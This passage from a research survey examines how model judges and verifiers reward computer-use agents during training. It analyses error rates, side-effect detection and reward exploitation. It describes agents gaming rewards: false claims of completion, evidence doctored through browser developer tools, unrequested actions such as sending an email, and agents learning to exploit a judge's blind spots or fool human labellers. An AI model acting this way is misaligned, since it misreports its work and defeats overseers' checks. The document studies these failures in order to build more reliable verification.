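The software around the agent can capture the evidence itself instead of relying on the agent's description. SmartSnap's program does this when it retrieves the numbered screens. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the program that runs the model carries out every tool call and signs a receipt for it with a secret key. The receipt contains coded fingerprints of the request and the result. The model has no access to the key, so it can't forge a receipt for an email search that never took place. *Actions with Receipts* (2026)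 goes further and ties each claim to an exact passage in the record of tool calls.

These methods address invented evidence by making some of it attested rather than just asserted by the agent. They also help a little with claims that something is absent, since a complete log would show every search for the large-print edition. But a receipt for a search with no results doesn't establish that the agent ran the right search. A real screenshot can also mislead, for instance if the agent used the browser's developer tools to change the price on the page before taking it.

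Omitted side effects are a bigger problem. Chen and colleagues describe an agent that had to add recipients to an email but also clicked "Send". A genuine screenshot of the completed address field would prove that the agent had added them but wouldn't show that it had also sent the email. SmartSnap's rule that unseen events are assumed not to have happened makes this worse. The rule prevents an agent from passing without showing the new recipients, but it also lets the agent pass when its evidence leaves out an action the user didn't want.

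A full log may not show side effects either. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) audited the changes that agents requested on business platforms, but had to leave out its web agent because that agent's record does not distinguish a click that submits a form from one that opens a menu. The paper calls for end-state checks that confirm nothing else changed.

Even checks on the end state have to look for unrequested changes. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) tests whether two benchmarks' checkers do this. It adds an unrequested change to a correct solution and runs the benchmark's checker on the result.

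*Fara-1.5* (2026) trains agents partly in synthetic applications, where it compares the whole database before and after each attempt that should change data. A model then decides whether the differences match the intended change "and nothing else". This would catch an extra order or a deleted record without anyone having to anticipate the error, and without help from the agent. But it requires privileged access to the database, and on live websites *Fara-1.5* uses the Universal Verifier, which has only the recording of the attempt.

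## What a verifier's errors do in training

A judge that takes little compute is a good source of rewards only if its errors are rare and hard to exploit, because training uses its wrong verdicts as well as its correct ones. How rare the errors must be depends partly on how good the agent is.

### The same judge with a weaker agent

In the book-order example, the verifier's precision fell sharply when it judged a weaker agent. To see why, let $p$ be the agent's success rate, $r$ the share of successes that the judge accepts, and $f$ the share of failures that it accepts. Out of all attempts, the judge rightly accepts a fraction $pr$ and wrongly accepts a fraction $(1-p)f$, so

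$$\text{precision} = \frac{pr}{pr + (1-p)f}$$

Suppose the judge accepts 90% of successes and 15% of failures. If the agent succeeds half the time, the judge accepts 45 successes and 7.5 failures in every 100 attempts, for a precision of 86%. If the agent succeeds one time in ten, the judge accepts 9 successes and 13.5 failures, for a precision of 40%. A developer who trains a model to imitate the accepted attempts would then be training it mostly on failures. With the same judge, the share of failures among accepted attempts is highest on the tasks where the agent succeeds least often.

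### Errors unrelated to what the agent does

Reinforcement learning uses the rejections as well as the acceptances. If the judge's errors don't depend on how the agent behaved, the expected reward is the overall chance of acceptance, as Li and colleagues show in an appendix to *OS-Themis*:

$$pr + (1-p)f = f + (r-f)\,p$$

As long as $r$ is larger than $f$, the agent can raise its reward only by succeeding more often. With the judge above, a 10-point increase in the success rate adds 7.5 points of reward instead of 10, so errors of this kind weaken the training signal but don't reverse it.

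The slope, $r - f$, is twice the balanced accuracy minus one. A judge with a balanced accuracy of 87.5% has a slope of 0.75, and a judge that guesses has a slope of zero. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), an analysis of training on noisy verdicts, points out that a negative slope would make the model worse as it trains.

These errors still harm a weak agent's training more. Many developers train with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), in which the agent makes several attempts at the same task and the algorithm compares each reward with the group's average. If an agent succeeds 10% of the time and makes eight attempts per group, every attempt fails in 43% of groups. A perfect judge would give all the attempts in those groups zero, so the agent would learn nothing from them. The judge in the example would accept at least one failure in 73% of those groups, and training would usually make that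 failed attempt more likely. If the errors are random, these updates mostly cancel out over many groups, but learning takes longer.

Making a judge stricter can make it a worse source of reward. Suppose the developer lowers $f$ from 15% to 10%, and $r$ falls from 90% to 80% as a result. For the agent that succeeds 10% of the time, precision rises from 40% to 47%, which helps with choosing examples. But the slope falls from 0.75 to 0.70, so the judge is slightly worse for reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues made their judge stricter by adding a model call that looks for overlooked failures. Their published precision and recall imply that $f$ fell from about 15% to 6%, while $r$ fell from 88% to 82%, so both precision and the slope improved.

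Small random errors seem to do limited damage. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model while corrupting some of the verdicts on its answers. With clean verdicts and ordinary GRPO, the model averaged 48.4% over six benchmarks. Rejecting 10% of correct answers lowered this to 47.8%, and accepting 10% of wrong answers lowered it to 46.8%. The acceptance rate was 90 percentage points higher for correct answers than for wrong ones in both cases, so this difference doesn't explain why false acceptances did more harm. They may do more harm because they also affect problems the model never solves, where there are no correct answers to reject.

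### Errors that the agent can cause

The straight-line formula no longer holds if $f$ depends on what the agent does. Take the task of changing a contract's delivery date and saving the file, with these invented figures:

| What the agent does | Share of attempts before training | Chance that the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Saves the new date | 30% | 90% |
| Fails and gives a vague final message | 68% | 5% |
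| Fails, but claims that it reopened the file and found the new date | 2% | 95% |

In a test before training, the judge accepts 90% of successes and only about 8% of failures, for a balanced accuracy of 91%. But an agent that always makes the false claim would get an average reward of 0.95, compared with 0.90 for an agent that always saves the file. The test hardly shows this error, the judge's worst, because the agent rarely makes the false claim before training, but training can make the claim common.

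On a task that the agent can't do, training can reinforce a false claim of success if the claim gets more reward than an ordinary failure, even if it gets no more than a real success would.

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a robot being trained to assemble a nut. A vision-language model judged from images whether the robot had finished, but it often gave the reward too early. The reward rose during training, even though the robot never completed the task.

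Judges of interface attempts have weaknesses that an agent could trigger in a similar way. Wan and colleagues tested CUAJudge, a judge that reads many screenshots at once, on 123 recordings in which a single screenshot was enough to decide the outcome. When they added other screenshots from the same recording to the decisive one, the judge's F1 score fell from 68% to 61%. Precision fell from 56% to 45% while recall rose slightly, so the judge became more lenient. Adding meaningless images of the same size did not lower the score, which suggests that the content of the added screenshots interfered, not just the amount of input.

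If a judge becomes more lenient as recordings get longer, training could reward an agent for taking unnecessary steps. Wan and colleagues didn't test whether agents learn to do this. The experiment also used a fairly small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and a larger one might perform better.

### A judge that searches before it reads

Wan and colleagues designed *SeekJudge* to avoid this interference. One 9-billion-parameter model plays four roles:

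1. It compares the screenshots before and after each action and writes a few lines about what changed.
2. It identifies what the agent clicked, so that a pair of coordinates becomes, say, "the Save button".
3. It reads the resulting text timeline, picks a screenshot that might settle the matter, and asks a specific question about it.
4. It answers that question from that screenshot alone.

The last two roles alternate for up to eight rounds. For the contract, the timeline might record a click on "Save" but omit the dialog that followed. The judge could then request a check for an error message in the screenshot taken after the click. The judge still can't open the file, so it would miss an unsaved edit that leaves no trace on the screen.

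The judge gives the whole attempt seven scores, for matters such as progress and the reliability of the evidence, and a small statistical model combines them into one score, $S$. It also classifies each of the $n$ steps, with a score $s_k$ between −0.15 for a harmful step and 0.15 for one that completes part of the task. The reward is

$$R = S + \frac{2}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} s_k$$

A false claim of completion can earn the agent a step-score penalty of 0.15. In a 15-step attempt, that lowers the reward by only 0.02, so protection against false claims depends mostly on $S$.

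The judge is cheap to run, partly because each model call includes at most two images. Wan and colleagues estimate that using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as the judge would cost hundreds of times as much. The judge also does part of its work while the agent is still operating the software, which cut the extra time per round of interaction from 18.3 to 7.9 seconds.

They argue that such judges can replace scripts partly because scripts are less reliable than they seem. They ran Codex as a judge on about 1,000 recordings that scripts had already labelled, and the two disagreed on 71. A person reviewed those 71 without knowing which verdict came from which source, and agreed with Codex on 48 and with the scripts on 23. This is good evidence that the scripts were wrong in many of these cases. But the test used Codex rather than the cheap judge, and a person reviewing a recording can't see a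 hidden state that the script may have read correctly.

### Training on a judge's verdicts instead of the scripts'

Earlier experiments, including those by Li and colleagues and by Cui and colleagues, compared agents trained on one judge's verdicts with the untrained agent or with agents trained on another judge's verdicts. Wan and colleagues believe they were the first to compare training on a judge's verdicts with training on the benchmark's own scripts.

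They used three parts of OSWorld: the Chrome browser, the presentation program Impress, and operating-system tasks. They trained two models on each part separately, for 75 updates with eight tasks per update and eight attempts at each task. The table averages results across the three parts. Scripts measured success in every row, whichever reward the agent had trained on.

| Model | Source of reward | Success on training tasks | Success on test tasks |
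|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Scripts | 46.6% | 22.9% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | CUAJudge | 37.7% | 24.5% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | OS-Themis | 17.6% | 22.5% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | SeekJudge | 38.9% | 28.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Scripts | 56.2% | 30.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | CUAJudge | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | OS-Themis | 42.8% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | SeekJudge | 48.9% | 31.6% |

Models trained with SeekJudge's reward had success rates on test tasks that averaged 3.3 points higher than those of models trained with the scripts' reward, with a standard error of 1.15 points. The gain was 5.1 points for UI-TARS and 1.5 points for Qwen. Since the standard error for one model is about 1.6 points, Qwen's gain could be due to chance.

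The standard error also covers only the variation between repeated runs on the same tasks. Each part had 12 to 24 training tasks and 12 to 23 test tasks, so a different selection of tasks could have changed the result by more than the standard error.

Because scripts measured the outcome, an agent trained on the same scripts should have had an advantage. It led SeekJudge's agent by more than seven points on the training tasks for both models, but the lead disappeared on new tasks. Each of the 12 operating-system training tasks came up about 50 times, for a total of 400 attempts, so the script-trained agents may have learned habits that worked only on those tasks.

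SeekJudge's reward is also more detailed than pass or fail, which may explain some of the difference. Wan and colleagues tested this with UI-TARS on Impress. The model succeeded on 30.4% of test tasks after training with the scripts' reward, 35.9% with a pass-or-fail reward from SeekJudge, and 38.8% with SeekJudge's full reward. So SeekJudge's reward led to better results than the scripts' even without the extra detail, at least in that one setting.

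SeekJudge's verdicts may have been more informative than the scripts' verdicts. On the web attempts that experts labelled for Lù and colleagues, scripts accepted 56% of the successes and, as their precision implies, about 4% of the failures, which gives a slope of 0.52. SeekJudge accepted 79% of the successes and about 10% of the failures, for a slope of 0.69. It was less precise than the scripts but would have given reinforcement learning a stronger signal. OSWorld's repaired scripts may be better than those web scripts, so this explanation may not hold there.

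SeekJudge still relied partly on scripts. Before training, Wan and colleagues fitted the statistical model that produces $S$ on about 1,000 attempts from the same three parts of OSWorld, using the scripts' verdicts as labels. A developer working with new software would have no such labels. When Wan and colleagues instead fitted the model on existing collections of labelled recordings, UI-TARS reached 36.5% on Impress, still six points above its score with the scripts' reward. But one of those collections includes OSWorld attempts with script labels, so this version also relied partly on scripts.

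### Accepted by the judge, rejected by the scripts

During training, Wan and colleagues recorded both the scripts' and the judge's verdicts on every attempt. If the agent learns to exploit the judge, the judge's pass rate should rise faster than the scripts'. The table shows the changes for the Qwen model, in percentage points.

| Source of reward | Rise in judge's pass rate | Rise in scripts' pass rate | Judge minus scripts, start | Judge minus scripts, end |
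|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | −7.4 | +17.7 |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | +8.2 | +12.4 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | −16.9 | −13.9 |

At the start of training, CUAJudge accepted fewer attempts than the scripts did. By the end, at least 18% of attempts passed CUAJudge but failed the script. Testing CUAJudge on the untrained agent's attempts would have made it look too strict, with no sign that it would later pass so many attempts that the scripts failed.

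Some of the attempts that only the judge accepted may have been correct. But script errors seem unlikely to explain most of a 25-point change, since the scripts were the same throughout. People would have to label attempts from the end of the run to find out how many were real successes.

The pass rate measured by the scripts rose about two-thirds as much as SeekJudge's. OS-Themis stayed stricter than the scripts, and its pass rate rose only slightly faster than theirs, but the agent learned less than it did with SeekJudge. A strict judge may be harder to exploit but still train the agent poorly if it rejects too many successes.

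Each of these short runs used 4,800 attempts, less than a tenth of the 51,200 in the modest training run that Sun and colleagues used to estimate costs. The gap between SeekJudge and the scripts widened by 4.2 points during these runs and might have widened further in a longer one.

### Stricter judging on real phones

Scripts can't provide this kind of comparison for most live apps. vivo AI Lab's *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent trained largely on real phones, with current apps and signed-in accounts. A model judge supplied the reward.

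At first, the judge gave each attempt one overall verdict, under rules that let an attempt pass if it met any one of several conditions. An agent can exploit such rules by learning to meet whichever condition is easiest. The lab replaced them with a list of conditions, each tied to a particular screenshot, and required all of them to hold. It also ran the judge five times on each attempt instead of once. Success on the lab's own benchmark of 150 phone tasks rose from 72.52% to 77.42%.

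The lab attributes the gain to more accurate measurement of the same goal. But it introduced repeated judging and stricter conditions together, so the result doesn't show which one mattered. Repeated judging can only correct random errors, whereas stricter conditions might also help when a judge always misreads the same screen.

The gain is also only about seven tasks out of 150. If each figure came from a single independent run, the standard error of the difference would be about five percentage points, as large as the gain.

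Model judges also scored the benchmark, and experts decided only the attempts on which the judges disagreed. If those judges shared a weakness with the judge used in training, an agent that exploited it would have scored higher on the benchmark too. The finished agent completed 84.9% of AndroidWorld, which is scored by scripts, so much of its skill is evidently real. But vivo AI Lab doesn't give AndroidWorld results for the two ways of judging.

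A reward can be exploitable even when the judge makes no mistakes. For a task with $N$ necessary sub-goals, the lab gives this reward to an attempt that reaches $D$ of them in $T$ steps:

$$R = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{D}{N} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{N}{T}$$

The second term is meant to discourage detours, but the formula as published would reward quitting. An agent that reaches all four sub-goals of a task in eight steps gets 0.75, while an agent that gives up after one step, having achieved nothing, gets 2. The training program presumably limits the second term somehow, since the trained agent does complete tasks.

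### Can a fixed judge keep up?

As an agent improves, a fixed judge's precision tends to rise because more of the agent's attempts succeed. But the remaining failures may be harder to recognise. *Variation in Verification* had the same verifiers check written answers from weaker and stronger models, and they caught far fewer of the stronger models' mistakes. Weak models often contradicted themselves, while strong ones tended to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

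Something similar could happen with the contract. A weak agent might stop at an error message, which is easy to spot, while a stronger one might change the date correctly but save it in an old version of the file. Suppose the agent's success rate rises from 10% to 50%, while the share of failures that the judge accepts rises from 15% to 40%. With $r$ still at 90%, precision rises from 40% to 69%, but the slope falls from 0.75 to 0.50. A developer who tracked only precision would think the judge was getting better.

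The evidence from interface agents is mixed. In Wan and colleagues' experiments, agents trained on verdicts from CUAJudge or OS-Themis had lower test success after 75 updates than after 15, averaged over both models and all three parts of OSWorld. Test success kept rising when the scripts provided the reward. The two judges therefore seem to have become less useful as training went on, although overfitting to the small training sets could also have contributed to the drop.

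Li and colleagues had better results with a fixed judge on phone tasks. They trained an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B and used the same small model, run inside OS-Themis, as its judge. The agent's success rate on AndroidWorld rose from 47.6% to 53.4%. The small judge worked almost as well as one with 235 billion parameters, which raised the rate to 54.7%, a difference of one or two tasks out of 116.

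In a larger run with 1,024 tasks, Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter agent and raised its success rate from 45.3% to 55.6%. The run used the large judge and a penalty that kept the agent close to its original behaviour. Such a penalty makes the agent less likely to exploit the judge's errors, but it also limits how much the agent can change. They warn that an agent might discover screens that the judge misreads.

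Developers can also update the judge during training. WebRL, a method for training web agents, trains its reward model on the current agent's attempts, according to Hu and colleagues. They still regard keeping judges reliable under sustained training as an open problem. *V1* (2026), which trained one model both to write code and to compare its own solutions, provides some support for updating. The model compared solutions more accurately after practising on its latest output than after practising on output from before training.

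Updating the verifier costs money, however. *OpenWebRL* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to judge web attempts, at about $545 for the 43,200 verdicts in a typical run. To save money, it trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on GPT-4.1's verdicts for 12,500 attempts. At the same price per verdict, those labels would cost about $158, so collecting four new sets during a run would cost more than using GPT-4.1 throughout. The small judge would also learn GPT-4.1's mistakes.

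*Double-Helix Co-Training for Computer-Use Generator and Verifier Models* (ICML 2026) alternates between training the judge and training the agent. At a given point in a task, the judge learns to prefer the action from a trusted demonstration to the one the agent would have taken. The judge then scores the agent's steps, and the reward for the whole attempt is the lowest step score or a softened version of it. The alternatives the judge learns from change as the agent changes.

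This requires trusted demonstrations, but not a stronger model to label every new attempt. The judge might also learn to reject a valid route because the demonstrator took another one. Scoring an attempt by its worst step makes it harder for an agent to hide a serious mistake among good steps, but it could also penalize an agent that corrects its mistake. This happened when Li and colleagues required every milestone to pass.

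The trained judge had the highest precision yet reported on the web attempts from Lù and colleagues, and the 7-billion-parameter agent was competitive on ScreenSpot and Mind2Web. ScreenSpot tests whether a model can find the right element on a screen, so it doesn't show whether the agent completes more tasks. High precision on a fixed set of recordings also doesn't show whether the judge stays accurate as the agent it is training changes.

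A more direct test would be to save attempts from the beginning, middle and end of a long training run and have people label them. Researchers could then calculate $r$ and $f$ at each stage, for both a fixed judge and an updated one. Labelling 100 attempts from each stage would take about 235 hours for each judge, at the 47 minutes per attempt that OSReward's labels took. For tasks with hidden state, the labellers would also need the saved end states, because an agent that had learned to exploit the judge's blind spots could also fool people who saw only the recordings the judge saw.
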